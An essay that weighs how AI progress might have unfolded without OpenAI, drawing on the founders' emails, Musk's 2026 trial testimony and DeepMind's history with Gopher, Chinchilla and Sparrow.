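# AI progress in a world without OpenAI

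## What does it mean to imagine AI without OpenAI?

OpenAI is the American AI company that makes ChatGPT. It began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, partly because its founders did not want Google and DeepMind, the London laboratory Google had bought, to be the only ones building advanced AI. Almost eleven years later, people still argue over what it changed. Some think it caused a commercial race that brought powerful AI closer by years. Others think the technology was coming anyway and OpenAI happened to get there first.

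Each of these views contains a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if some past event had gone differently. Working one out means choosing a point of divergence (the event where the imagined history leaves the real one), keeping everything before it the same, and tracing the consequences. Nobody can test the answer by experiment. Two people who seem to disagree about OpenAI may just be imagining changes to different events or considering different consequences.

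### The history as it happened

In January 2014 Google confirmed that it was buying DeepMind, then a little-known start-up, for a price that press reports put at $400 million to $500 million, according to the news agency report *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014). Google's own group, Google Brain, had already been working since 2011 on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means running examples through the network, measuring the error in its output and adjusting each parameter slightly to reduce the error.

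OpenAI (2015) announced its founding on 11 December 2015, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and Ilya Sutskever as research director. Donors had committed $1 billion, but OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Language models were not part of the plan. In Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’*, Altman recalls that they were still a distant idea and that the team was trying to play video games. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), he picks out three results from 2017: a program that played the video game Dota one-on-one, a language model that had learned to track the sentiment of a text, and a way of training a system from human preferences.

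In the same year, Google researchers published the transformer, the neural network design that made today's systems possible. It processes all the words of a passage at once, while earlier designs went through them in order. This suits chips that do many calculations in parallel, so it became practical to train much larger networks on much more text.

A large language model is such a network, trained to predict the hidden next word in a passage. After each prediction, its parameters are corrected, and the process repeats across a very large body of text. To answer a question, the trained network predicts a likely next word, adds it to the text and predicts again.

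OpenAI quickly adopted Google's design. GPT-1 appeared in June 2018 with about 117 million parameters, GPT-2 in February 2019 with 1.5 billion, and GPT-3 in mid-2020 with 175 billion. Enlarging a model and its training data in this way is called scaling, and it requires more compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each word fragment of training text. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion fragments, which gives roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. Scaling laws made spending on this much compute look like less of a gamble. These are empirical formulas that predict how a model's error falls as size, data and compute grow. Researchers could fit them on small models and estimate a large model's error before paying to train it. Much of the money came from Microsoft, which invested $1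 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, a few months after OpenAI set up a for-profit arm.

GPT-3 was good at continuing a text but unreliable at doing what a user asked. OpenAI's main remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People mark which of two answers from the model they prefer. A second network learns from these choices to score answers roughly as people would, and further training then pushes the language model towards answers that score well. OpenAI used this method to turn a successor of GPT-3 into ChatGPT, which it opened to the public on 30 November 2022. GPT-4 followed in March 2023.

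The number of competitors then grew quickly. *Cuatro años de ChatGPT*, Pacheco's column in the Mexican newspaper *Excélsior*, lists the events of 2023: Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI, Meta gave researchers its Llama model in February, Anthropic released Claude in March, Musk launched xAI in July, former DeepMind and Meta researchers started Mistral in France, and Google merged its two AI groups and released the first Gemini at the end of the year. China's large technology companies also released models, and new firms such as DeepSeek appeared there.

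In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely available product of reasoning training. In this technique, the model writes out its reasoning at length before it answers, an automatic check grades the result (such as the solution to a mathematics problem or a program that must pass its tests), and reinforcement learning strengthens the kinds of reasoning that led to correct results. Unlike RLHF, which needs people's opinions about answers, reasoning training needs problems whose answers a machine can check.

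By November 2026 no company was clearly in front. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a Hindi news report, counts 44 major models from four American companies in the year to 18 November: 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta. That month Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of an independent index of model ability, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. ChatGPT still had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, though El Observador's *ChatGPT cumple cuatro años* (2026) puts Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in revenue.

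Imagining the field without OpenAI involves more than crossing one name off the list of AI companies. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and the founder of xAI had been OpenAI's co-chair. If OpenAI had not been founded in 2015, the 2026 list would be missing other companies too, or at least have different ones in their place.

### Which event to remove

"Without OpenAI" can mean at least three things.

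It can mean that OpenAI is never founded. In December 2015 the donors and researchers do not come together, and Sutskever and his colleagues work somewhere else. The transformer presumably still appears, since it came from researchers at Google. Work with OpenAI's name on it, including the early work on RLHF and the whole GPT series, has to come from another source or not at all. We still have to decide whether only this laboratory failed to form or whether nobody was willing to fund a rival to Google. In the first case, a similar laboratory might have opened a year later under another name.

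Imagining AI without OpenAI can mean imagining that OpenAI publishes GPT-2 but never scales it up to GPT-3. Its leaders might prefer to work on robots and games, or they might want to build the larger model but find no rich backer. These two cases lead to different outcomes, because only a team that believes in scaling could take the idea to a wealthier employer.

It can also mean that OpenAI builds ChatGPT in 2022 but does not release it. Every rival has still been able to read the GPT-3 paper for more than two years, outside developers have been paying to use GPT-3, and the papers on RLHF are public. But there is no public demonstration that very large numbers of people want to talk to such a system, and none of the investment and hurry that followed it.

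An answer for one of these histories does not carry over to the others. Suppose Google would have released a comparable chatbot within six months of November 2022 even if ChatGPT had stayed private. ChatGPT's release would then have made little difference to when chatbots arrived. But that would tell us almost nothing about a history in which OpenAI was never founded, because Google would not have had GPT-3 as an example.

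Of the three scenarios, the one that diverges earliest removes the most, but it would not necessarily cause the longest delay. It is quite possible that an OpenAI that existed but stalled would have held the field back more than no OpenAI at all. If OpenAI had never been founded, its researchers could have spent those years at Google, next to the transformer's inventors and with far more compute than a non-profit could buy. If it had been founded but never scaled, they would have stayed together in a laboratory that was short of money or focused on other research.

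We could also imagine a more drastic history, in which nobody in the 2000s and 2010s took artificial general intelligence (AGI) seriously. AGI means an AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, and both DeepMind and OpenAI set out to build it. Without that ambition there would be no DeepMind either, so we couldn't use this history to work out what Google and DeepMind would have done without competition from OpenAI, which is the comparison most critics of OpenAI have in mind.

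### Replaceability

A small town needs a driver for its morning bus, and a woman takes the job. Her passengers get to work because she drives them. But she is replaceable, because if she had turned the job down, the next applicant would have driven the same route on the same mornings. If no other applicant had a licence, the bus would have stood idle until somebody got one. If that took three months, the difference she made is three months of bus service. And if the next applicant was a reckless driver, the bus would still have run on time without her, but her passengers would have been less safe.

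Hardly anyone disputes that ChatGPT made the public notice AI, but to measure what OpenAI changed, we need to know how much later the public would have noticed without it. This applies to praise as well as blame. Critch (2023), in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, asked for less vilification of OpenAI when many people concerned with AI risk were blaming it for a race. Anyone who defends OpenAI for alerting the public has to show that no other company's product would have done so soon afterwards, just as a critic has to show that no other company would have started the race.

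Arguments that someone else would have made the same advances also tend to depend on OpenAI having existed. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* considers whether anyone else would have used RLHF if its early advocates had not worked on it. One participant in the essay's discussion replies that someone very probably would have, because John Schulman's team built ChatGPT, and Schulman already specialised in reinforcement learning, had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded, and would have found RLHF or something as good. This is a reasonable argument about one technique inside OpenAI, but it doesn't apply to a world without OpenAI, since GPT-3 was OpenAI's model and Schulman was one of its founding members.

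### What might have come out differently

After choosing a single point of divergence, we still have to choose which outcomes to examine, and these outcomes can change independently of one another.

The first widely used chatbot is the easiest milestone to date. It depends as much on a decision to release as on research, so a cautious company with a good model could delay it for years. A separate milestone is when frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time, reach a particular level, such as GPT-4's score on some set of tests. That date is when any laboratory first has a model that good, whether or not the public knows. In a world of secretive laboratories, it might hardly change even if the first popular chatbot came much later.

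Most people in this argument ultimately care about when AGI arrives. A two-year delay in ChatGPT would not necessarily delay AGI by two years. The delay might shrink if faster chips became available in the meantime and let a late starter catch up quickly, or it might grow if the early product had drawn in money and talent that sped up everything after it.

Competitors can be counted, at least roughly, but there is no agreed way to measure how careful they are. Care might mean months of testing before release, a willingness to hold a model back, or the share of researchers who work on safety, and a company can do well on one of these and badly on another. More competitors need not mean less care, although many people assume it does.

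So the question "Did OpenAI matter?" may have no single answer, even for one person. Someone could consistently believe that OpenAI brought the first popular chatbot forward by two years, barely changed the date of AGI, and made every laboratory more careless. Someone else could believe that AGI will come much earlier because of OpenAI, and that the public is better prepared for it.

### The two positions

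On one view, Google, with DeepMind, would lead AI research without a close rival if OpenAI had never existed. Google would have no reason to hurry, because it earns its money elsewhere, a chatbot that makes things up could embarrass it, and its researchers could spend an extra year on testing without losing anything. On this account, OpenAI put every laboratory under pressure to move quickly by showing what a scaled-up language model could do and then selling it. Without OpenAI, powerful AI would be years further off, and fewer companies would be pursuing it, so they would find it easier to agree to slow down. People who think the safety of advanced AI is an unsolved problem see those extra years as the main loss.

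On the other view, OpenAI was early and replaceable. The transformer was public, computing grew cheaper every year, and several of the richest companies in the world had reason to want machines that could handle language. Somebody would have tried a bigger model, seen that it worked and kept going. If another company had done so first, the dates would have shifted only a little. Some who hold this view add that a late start might have been worse, because progress would have come suddenly, on hardware that was already available, and the public would have had no earlier, weaker systems to learn from. They also doubt that Google would have remained the only leader for long, or that it would have been especially careful if it had.

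OpenAI's founders do not fit neatly into either camp. In their 2015 announcement, they treated human-level AI as likely to come within reach at an unpredictable date, whoever built it, and they were concerned about who would be in the lead when it did.

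## Why did the founders want a rival to Google and DeepMind?

OpenAI's founders explained their reasons to one another by email, and many of the emails are now public because Musk, one of the founders, sued OpenAI and his co-founder Altman in 2024. Habryka's *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* (2024) gathers messages from the court filings and OpenAI's blog posts. The collection is incomplete. Both sides had reason to pick messages that helped them, some passages are redacted, and the founders also talked by phone. But they wrote these emails before anyone knew how OpenAI would turn out, so the emails are better evidence of motive than anything the founders have said since.

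### What they wrote to each other

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that almost definitely nobody could stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI and guessed that he could recruit many of the top fifty or so researchers. Some sort of non-profit would hold the technology on the world's behalf. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

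By 24 June Altman had a plan for the laboratory. It would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", because he thought the safest future was one in which many people held the power of AI. Five people would govern the laboratory: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. They would decide what was good for the world when it wasn't obvious. Musk agreed to all of it. Giving five people this authority fit poorly with the aim of spreading power, and two years later the founders fell out over who should hold it.

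Once OpenAI existed, Musk worried mainly about DeepMind. On 19 February 2016 he estimated that DeepMind's chance of building "a deep mind" within two or three years was perhaps less than 50% but probably more than 10%. Three days later, in an exchange about researchers' pay, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

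In 2017 the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company that could raise far more money. Musk wanted initial control, although he said it would soon be diluted. On 20 September Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, sent Musk and Altman a message about their doubts. They reminded Musk that he feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and head, and said that they feared it too. They argued that it would therefore be a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would not fund OpenAI again until they firmly committed to staying.

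Sutskever and Brockman had seen that the argument against DeepMind controlling AGI applied to any one person controlling it, including one of their own colleagues. In the public emails, neither they nor Musk offered evidence that Hassabis wanted to be a dictator. In the discussion beneath Habryka's archive, one reader asks why the founders singled Hassabis out. Another suggests that they expected DeepMind to build one dominant system under one authority, while they wanted many people to have access to AI. If so, they objected more to DeepMind's plan than to Hassabis himself. Hassabis took no part in the correspondence, so we have only one side, and DeepMind's actual conduct is better evidence of what it would have done with a lead.

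By 2018 Musk had stopped believing that OpenAI could be a counterweight to Google on its own. On 31 January Andrej Karpathy, a founding OpenAI researcher who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, sent him a count of papers submitted to a leading deep learning conference. Google had submitted 83, and the strongest universities between 20 and 30 each. Musk forwarded the count to OpenAI's leaders and told them they were "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". The next day he wrote that only some form of merger with Tesla gave them any hope of becoming a counterweight, and that even then the chance was small.

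On 17 December 2018 Altman reported to Musk that OpenAI was making fast progress on language, and he hoped it would have a good dialogue bot the following year. OpenAI was still renting computing from Google, but Altman was working on a deal to move it to Microsoft. On 26 December Musk put the probability of OpenAI being relevant beside DeepMind and Google at 0%, "Not 1%", unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. He said it would need billions of dollars a year, immediately. He also wrote that humanity's future was unfortunately in the hands of someone whose name is redacted in the court copy in Habryka's archive. The Tech Emails Files, an index of exhibits from the trial, gives the name as "Demis".

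Musk made this forecast conditional on resources, and within a year OpenAI had its for-profit arm and its first billion dollars from Microsoft, so its later success does not prove him wrong. The email shows that three years after helping to found OpenAI, one of the best-informed people in the field did not think it was likely to succeed.

### Musk's account under oath

Musk explained his reasons in court in Oakland, California, in April 2026, testifying for more than seven hours over three days, according to The Indian Express. He said he had asked Larry Page, Google's co-founder, what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. By Musk's account, Page replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. Musk told the court that OpenAI exists because of this insult. He said he had asked himself what the opposite of Google would be,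 and decided it was a non-profit that published its code for anyone to use. CNN's *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* reports that he spoke of wanting "some sort of counterpoint" to Google. CNN asked Google for comment, but the report includes no reply.

Witnesses in the lawsuit had a stake in its outcome. Musk was seeking $150 billion in damages and owned an AI company that competed with OpenAI, while Altman and Brockman had a company to protect. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, who was paid to argue its case, told the jury that Musk had himself pushed for a for-profit structure, left when he could not get full control, and sued to hobble a competitor.

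Parts of Musk's testimony fit the older record better than others. He talked about his lost friendship with Page in a television interview in May 2023, as Fortune (2023) reported, more than a year before he filed the case, so he did not invent the quarrel for the trial. But it does not appear in the public emails from the founding period. Musk also testified that OpenAI was his idea, but Altman proposes the project in the earliest of these emails. The emails about openness are awkward for Musk too. In January 2016 a correspondent warned him that giving AI away could make the world less safe. Sutskever replied to the group that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime, to which Musk answered "Yup".

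The court did not settle any of this. *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (OPB, 2026) reports that on 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, a jury of nine found that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, and the judge accepted its finding. The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose (Fortune, 2026). Musk said he would appeal. *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary on Mondaq, reports that as of August he had not yet done so, and that the two sides were in mediation while his competition claims and OpenAI's counterclaims continued.

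### The argument in its parts

With the personal quarrels set aside, the founders' case for a new laboratory runs roughly like this:

1. Nobody can stop humanity from building AGI.
2. If nothing changes, Google will probably build it first, most likely through DeepMind.
3. It would be dangerous for one company or one person to control AGI, especially people who don't take its risks seriously.
4. A non-profit that attracts the best researchers could reach AGI first, or at least keep pace, and would share the benefits widely.
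5. So it would be good to start one.

Altman started from the premise that nobody could stop AGI, and so treated the matter as a question of who would build it. He did not ask whether a new laboratory would make it come sooner. That question still mattered, because it may be possible to delay something that can't be stopped. Suppose, with invented dates, that Google working alone would have built AGI in 2045, and that competition from OpenAI means somebody builds it in 2035. Altman would have been right that nobody could stop it, but because of OpenAI the world would have had ten fewer years to prepare.

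So someone can believe both that AGI was inevitable and that OpenAI mattered a great deal without contradiction. The two beliefs conflict only if "inevitable" means that AGI will arrive at about the same date whoever works on it. Anyone who believes that can still say OpenAI changed who was in front, but not that it sped anything up.

The founders' premises are also in tension. The claim that nobody can stop AI is most convincing when there are many builders, since the others would continue if one stopped, but the claim that the world needs a rival to Google is most convincing when Google is the only builder. If Google really had been alone, slowing AI down would have looked easier in 2015 than at any time since, because there would have been only one company to persuade or regulate. Altman could still have replied that Google would never agree to stop. That is possible, but it is a claim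 about Google's leaders, and it is much less certain than his general remark about humanity.

The founders' views of what drives progress raise a similar difficulty. In February 2016 Sutskever wrote that AI was out of reach because key ideas were missing, that powerful ideas come from top people, and that large computing clusters matter less. If he was right, fifty outstanding researchers in a new laboratory could overtake Google, but they could also change the date of AGI by a lot. By July 2017 he was telling Musk that hardware limited what researchers could discover, and that with enough of it they would find the right algorithms. On this view individual researchers are largely replaceable, and a new laboratory speeds up AI mainly by bringing in more money for chips, as OpenAI later did on a large scale. Under either view, the founders could not consistently treat the date as fixed while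 expecting their own laboratory to make a decisive difference to the research.

The argument for a rival leaves out the possibility that a rival would make matters worse, though the founders did come to see this. Karpathy warned Musk in January 2018 that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete but kept publishing its research, it might just be helping Google for free, since Google could copy any advance and apply it at a larger scale. The same day, Brockman wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". In the charter it drafted that April, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any careful, well-intentioned project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. The promise was an attempt to create a rival to Google without a race. But OpenAI itself would have to judge whether the other project was careful enough, and its founders had started from the belief that the leading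 project wasn't careful enough.

### Did Google have a monopoly in 2015?

Musk still maintains that Google "had more or less a monopoly on AI" when he helped to found OpenAI, but he was less categorical in his emails at the time. On 22 November 2015 he told Brockman to announce a much bigger sum than $100 million, because otherwise OpenAI would sound hopeless next to what "Google or Facebook" were spending. Brockman's pay figures from the following February include Facebook and Apple, as well as Google, among the companies offering researchers very large sums.

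Plenty of strong AI research happened outside Google. Facebook opened an AI laboratory in 2013 under Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning. In 2014 the Chinese search company Baidu hired Andrew Ng, who had helped to start Google Brain, and in December 2015 his team published a speech recognition system that worked in both English and Mandarin. That same month, Microsoft researchers in Beijing won the field's best-known image recognition contest with a 152-layer network. They had found that very deep networks train much better if each layer's input can also skip past that layer. This technique was one of two main ingredients of Google's 2017 transformer that came from outside the company. The other was attention, a way for a network to weigh how much each word matters to the others. Researchers around Yoshua Bengio at the University of Montreal had introduced it for translation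 in 2014.

Brockman's review of the field for Musk in January 2018 also suggests that many advances came from outside Google and DeepMind. Apart from two headline demonstrations, one by DeepMind and one by OpenAI, he listed eight breakthroughs that practitioners admired. Three came from Google or DeepMind, three from graduate students, one from Facebook and one from the chip company Nvidia. He was making a case for OpenAI, and several of the people on the list now worked there, so his selection may favor his colleagues. Even so, it would have been hard to draw up an honest list that credited Google with nearly everything.

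Google's lead in computing was much larger. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 GPUs, the chips used to train neural networks, while Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600. He was guessing at competitors' numbers in a message asking for money to buy more chips, and his figures are from two years after the founding in 2015. Even if he was wrong by a factor of two, no other laboratory he mentioned came close to Google Brain. Karpathy said in January 2018 that DeepMind had spent around $250 million in 2016, excluding computing costs, which was a small amount for a parent company with a profit of about $20 billion.

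Google was therefore well ahead in money and computing power and had a large share of the best researchers, but it had nothing like a monopoly on ideas. Facebook and Microsoft were also rich enough to buy more chips if they decided that AI was worth it. In 2015 they lacked DeepMind's explicit aim of building AGI and, in the founders' view, the right attitude. By April 2016 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had called Musk's fears about AI "hysterical". A stronger Facebook would have competed with Google, but Musk would not have trusted it with AGI.

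Critics who imagine a world with Google alone in the lead rely on much the same picture of 2015 as Musk does. If Facebook, Microsoft or Baidu would have become serious competitors a few years later, OpenAI was less necessary than its founders thought, but the quiet period its critics regret losing would also have been shorter. The picture of Google alone in the lead is most accurate for about 2015 to 2018, when Google had a large advantage in computing and nobody else had shown what to do with that much of it. By June 2026, the judge in Musk's case had cited "fierce competition" in AI as a reason to doubt his remaining claims, according to Mondaq.

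### Musk's judgment in 2026

In a July 2026 interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, The Economist's editor-in-chief, Musk said that he had declined to take part in AI for a long time, and that he created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google (*The full-length interview with Elon Musk*, 2026). Anthropic then split off from OpenAI and, in his view, now leads the field. "It seems like my actions have really accelerated AI," he said, adding that he had not intended this.

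The remark carries some weight because people rarely volunteer that a project they are proud of had the opposite of its intended effect. But it is also convenient for Musk, who now runs an AI company of his own. He moved straight from this admission to the conclusion that every course of action leads to faster AI, so one can either be sad about it or join in. *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, The Economist's article on the interview, similarly says that his decision to look on the bright side of AI conveniently serves his interests.

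Musk's two claims are also hard to reconcile. If all roads led to faster AI, OpenAI's founding can't have made much difference to the pace, and if it did make a difference, at least one slower road was open in 2015. Musk didn't say how much slower it would have been. He did say that before Hassabis published a proposal for regulating AI that month, the two had discussed it for a few hours.

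## Would DeepMind have moved more slowly on its own?

Musk's regret at having sped AI up makes sense only if DeepMind would have moved more slowly had it stayed in the lead. A good deal of evidence supports that. DeepMind spent its first decade mostly on games and science, it kept its language models private, and Hassabis, who ran it until August 2026, has said that he would have liked more time. But a laboratory can be slower to make discoveries, or only slower to release them. Slower discovery would have delayed AGI itself, whereas slower release might only have delayed when the public heard about it.

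### What DeepMind chose to work on

Hassabis founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg, a researcher who helped popularize the term AGI. They liked problems with a clear finish, and began with Atari video games. DeepMind's program received the screen image and the score, tried moves, and became more likely to repeat the ones that raised the score. *Book Review*, a critical essay in the newsletter Millicosm, recounts that the team showed the program playing Breakout at the field's largest conference in December 2013. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, years before most experts had expected. A later version learned entirely from games against itself.

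Predicting the shapes of proteins, as AlphaFold does, was a different sort of problem because no program can generate its own data about proteins by playing. Working out one protein's shape by experiment is slow and expensive, but reading its sequence of amino acids is cheap, and biologists had billions of sequences. AlphaFold compares a protein with related proteins in other species. If two positions far apart in the sequence tend to mutate together, they are probably close together in the folded protein. The system has predicted more than 200 million structures, which over 3 million researchers use, according to Fortune (2026).

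DeepMind's work on games rested on a theory that intelligence would come from agents, programs that act in an environment and learn from what happens. *Reward Is Enough*, a 2021 paper by four senior DeepMind researchers, presented an extreme version of this theory, arguing that maximising reward in a rich enough environment could produce most of the abilities we call intelligent. A language model learns from text written by people and does not have to act, so on this theory it looked like an unlikely route to AGI. Hassabis still has some of these doubts. Early in 2026 he told Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, that nobody had yet worked out how to make AI learn continuously, and he still thought AGI might need one or two more big breakthroughs.

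DeepMind usually solved a problem, published the science and moved on. Google funded the work, so researchers didn't have to worry much about revenue, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*. Critics of OpenAI have this laboratory in mind when they imagine a slower world, and the description is fair up to about 2020. But DeepMind's publishing makes that slower world less likely, because Facebook and Microsoft could read its papers too, which would have made it hard for DeepMind to remain the sole leader.

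### Hassabis's plan for one careful project

Much of what is known about DeepMind's private plans comes from *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis. Mallaby talked with him for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. *The Infinity Man*, an otherwise admiring review, suggests that Mallaby may have grown a little too close to his subject. The book's account of what Hassabis wanted therefore comes largely from Hassabis himself, who gave it after OpenAI had overtaken DeepMind.

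Hassabis believed that AI would be safest if a single group built it. *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Mallaby's description of the idea, in which elite scientists would gather in a secluded research centre and work only on making superintelligence safe. The Wire's review notes that he also hoped an international body like CERN, the physics laboratory that European governments run together, would oversee the final steps to AGI.

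The plan called for care near the end, but it did not require anyone to go slowly before that. It may even have required speed, because a laboratory can only invite everyone to join it if it is clearly ahead. It also depended on somebody recognising in time that the end was near. So even if Hassabis had carried out the plan exactly as he describes it, DeepMind might have moved quickly for twenty years and slowed down for the last two.

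Hassabis did try to secure some of the authority he would have needed. When he sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, he bargained for an oversight committee as well as money. Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, attended a meeting of the committee at Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Both men then backed OpenAI. According to passages in the LessWrong review, Hassabis felt that they had listened to DeepMind's plans in order to use them against him. The committee no longer exists.

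Hassabis and Suleyman then tried to take DeepMind out of Google. Axios, citing the biography, reports that Hoffman pledged $1 billion towards making it independent and that lawyers and bankers pressed Google for three years, but Google did not let DeepMind leave.

Without OpenAI, the committee might have lasted longer, since its members would not have been founding a competitor. OpenAI is harder to blame for Google's refusal to release DeepMind. Google wanted to keep control even though those talks took place before ChatGPT, when OpenAI was no threat to its business. In the single-leader world, the imagined history in which Google leads with no close rival, Google's executives would therefore have decided DeepMind's pace. Around 2017 they weren't in much of a hurry either. The LessWrong reviewer concludes from Mallaby's account that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, was rather short-sighted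 about what AI could become.

### Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow

DeepMind's language models are better evidence than people's recollections, because we know roughly when the models existed and what the public could do with them.

DeepMind dates Gopher, its first very large language model, to December 2020, about half a year after OpenAI published GPT-3. Gopher had 280 billion parameters, against GPT-3's 175 billion. DeepMind announced it a year later in *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which lists Hassabis as an author and reports that Gopher beat all earlier models on most of 152 tasks. Outsiders couldn't use Gopher even after the announcement, by which time developers had been paying for access to GPT-3 for well over a year.

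DeepMind followed Gopher with Chinchilla, a smaller model trained on much more text, which performed better for the same compute. It published the finding in March 2022 but kept the model private. Hassabis later recalled that DeepMind's internal ethics board had discussed whether to withhold the finding too, because less scrupulous companies could use it to build stronger systems. DeepMind published the finding partly because other people already knew it. That reason would have been weaker with fewer laboratories training large models, so without OpenAI, DeepMind might have published less as well as released less.

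*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (September 2022) describes Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind built on Chinchilla and trained with human feedback and a list of rules. To answer questions of fact, Sparrow searched Google, added an extract from the results to its input and then generated a reply. The evidence it cited supported its answers 78% of the time, and people who tried to make it break a rule succeeded in 8% of cases. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two months after the paper appeared. In January 2023 The Independent reported that Sparrow might reach a private test that year, but it never became a public product.

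DeepMind had a model larger than GPT-3 for almost two years before ChatGPT came out, and a chatbot for at least two months, but it didn't let the public use either. This is strong evidence that DeepMind was slower than OpenAI to release its models.

Google's reasons are less certain. It mainly cited safety, although The Decoder suspected at the time that there were other reasons too. Hassabis was worried before ChatGPT appeared. He told TIME that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things". In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025), who conducted that interview, dates it to November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT's release. Hassabis had no defeat to explain away at that point, so the remark is stronger evidence than anything he said afterwards.

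His best-known statement came later, in a Guardian interview of August 2025 (reproduced in Fanatical Futurist, 2025). He said that if he'd had his way "we would have left it in the lab for longer", done more work like AlphaFold and perhaps cured cancer. But *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'* (Crouse, 2025) reports that in the same interview he said nobody, OpenAI included, had foreseen how people would use chatbots, and that DeepMind had been too close to its own technology. He had already told the Swiss newspaper NZZ that ChatGPT's popularity surprised him, because he knew such systems made things up and didn't expect so many people to want one anyway.

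DeepMind might have held Sparrow back for years if it kept the chatbot private out of caution, but a small public trial could have changed its mind in a few weeks if it did so only because it hadn't noticed the demand. Both explanations are probably partly true, so it is hard to say how long chatbots would have stayed in the laboratory.

DeepMind could have left a system in the laboratory for longer without building it any later. Hassabis's remark doesn't imply that the company would have trained weaker models in the meantime.

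### Why DeepMind did not build GPT-3

The main evidence that DeepMind was slower at research is that it didn't build GPT-3. In *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, a former employee says the laboratory clearly had the skill and resources to do so, and looks for an explanation in its culture.

DeepMind was used to problems with a clear criterion for success, such as beating the Go champion or predicting a protein structure that matches the real one. GPT-3 did not solve a problem of this kind. Nobody knew in advance how long to train it before it would become interesting, and the tests available at the time missed most of what was surprising about using it.

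DeepMind also did not reward the kind of people who built GPT-3. Few of them had the usual academic record in machine learning. They were building a large, complicated piece of software, and referees at academic conferences tended to reject such work as engineering with nothing new in it. Researchers who measure their success by prestigious publications have little reason to spend years on a project that may not produce one. The project could also easily have failed, since in 2019 it was far from obvious that getting better at predicting internet text would give a model so many useful abilities. The essay argues that OpenAI was willing to take this expensive risk partly because it still had something to prove.

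Mallaby writes that Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as brute force without intelligence. Hassabis more or less confirmed this when he told NZZ that his "research soul" was disappointed by how inelegant the approach was. The LessWrong reviewer thinks DeepMind underestimated scaling laws in about 2019 and fell behind for a while as a result.

This is good evidence that DeepMind would not have built GPT-3 in 2020. But DeepMind held back because it had misjudged the method, not because it saw the danger and chose to wait. A lab that is wrong about scaling speeds up as soon as someone shows it the result, and DeepMind had trained Gopher within about seven months of GPT-3's publication. Because DeepMind had GPT-3 to copy, Gopher shows how fast it could follow but is weak evidence of when it would have started alone. Without OpenAI, someone else might have provided the example,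 most obviously Google Brain, which was training its own large language models.

DeepMind might also have kept preferring agents for some time without OpenAI. Even at 280 billion parameters, Gopher benefited less from scale in logic and mathematics than in reading comprehension, and researchers who already doubted that text was enough could easily have taken this as confirmation.

That would have delayed large language models, but it's not clear that it would have delayed AGI by as much. Reasoning training rewards a language model for correct answers much as AlphaGo's training rewarded it for winning, and few laboratories knew more about this kind of learning than DeepMind. Judging by its record up to 2020, DeepMind might have come to language late and then made up part of the delay once it reached reasoning training, or it might have spent ten years on agents in simulated worlds and made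 little progress.

### Reasons to expect hurry

Hassabis's temperament is evidence against the idea that DeepMind would have been patient. According to the Millicosm review, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, said Hassabis was the only person he had met who was more competitive than he was. Mallaby told Axios that the classic criticism of Hassabis is that he is so consumed with winning, and with being the person who brings AI to the world, that it distorts DeepMind's mission. Knowles (2026), in *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, a review in The Spectator, also puts Hassabis's hope of being first to create AGI at the centre of the book. Someone who wants to be first may keep hurrying even with no rival in sight, because one could always appear. But he would risk less by slowing down, and it would have been much easier to persuade him to wait with a lead of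 five years than with a lead of five weeks.

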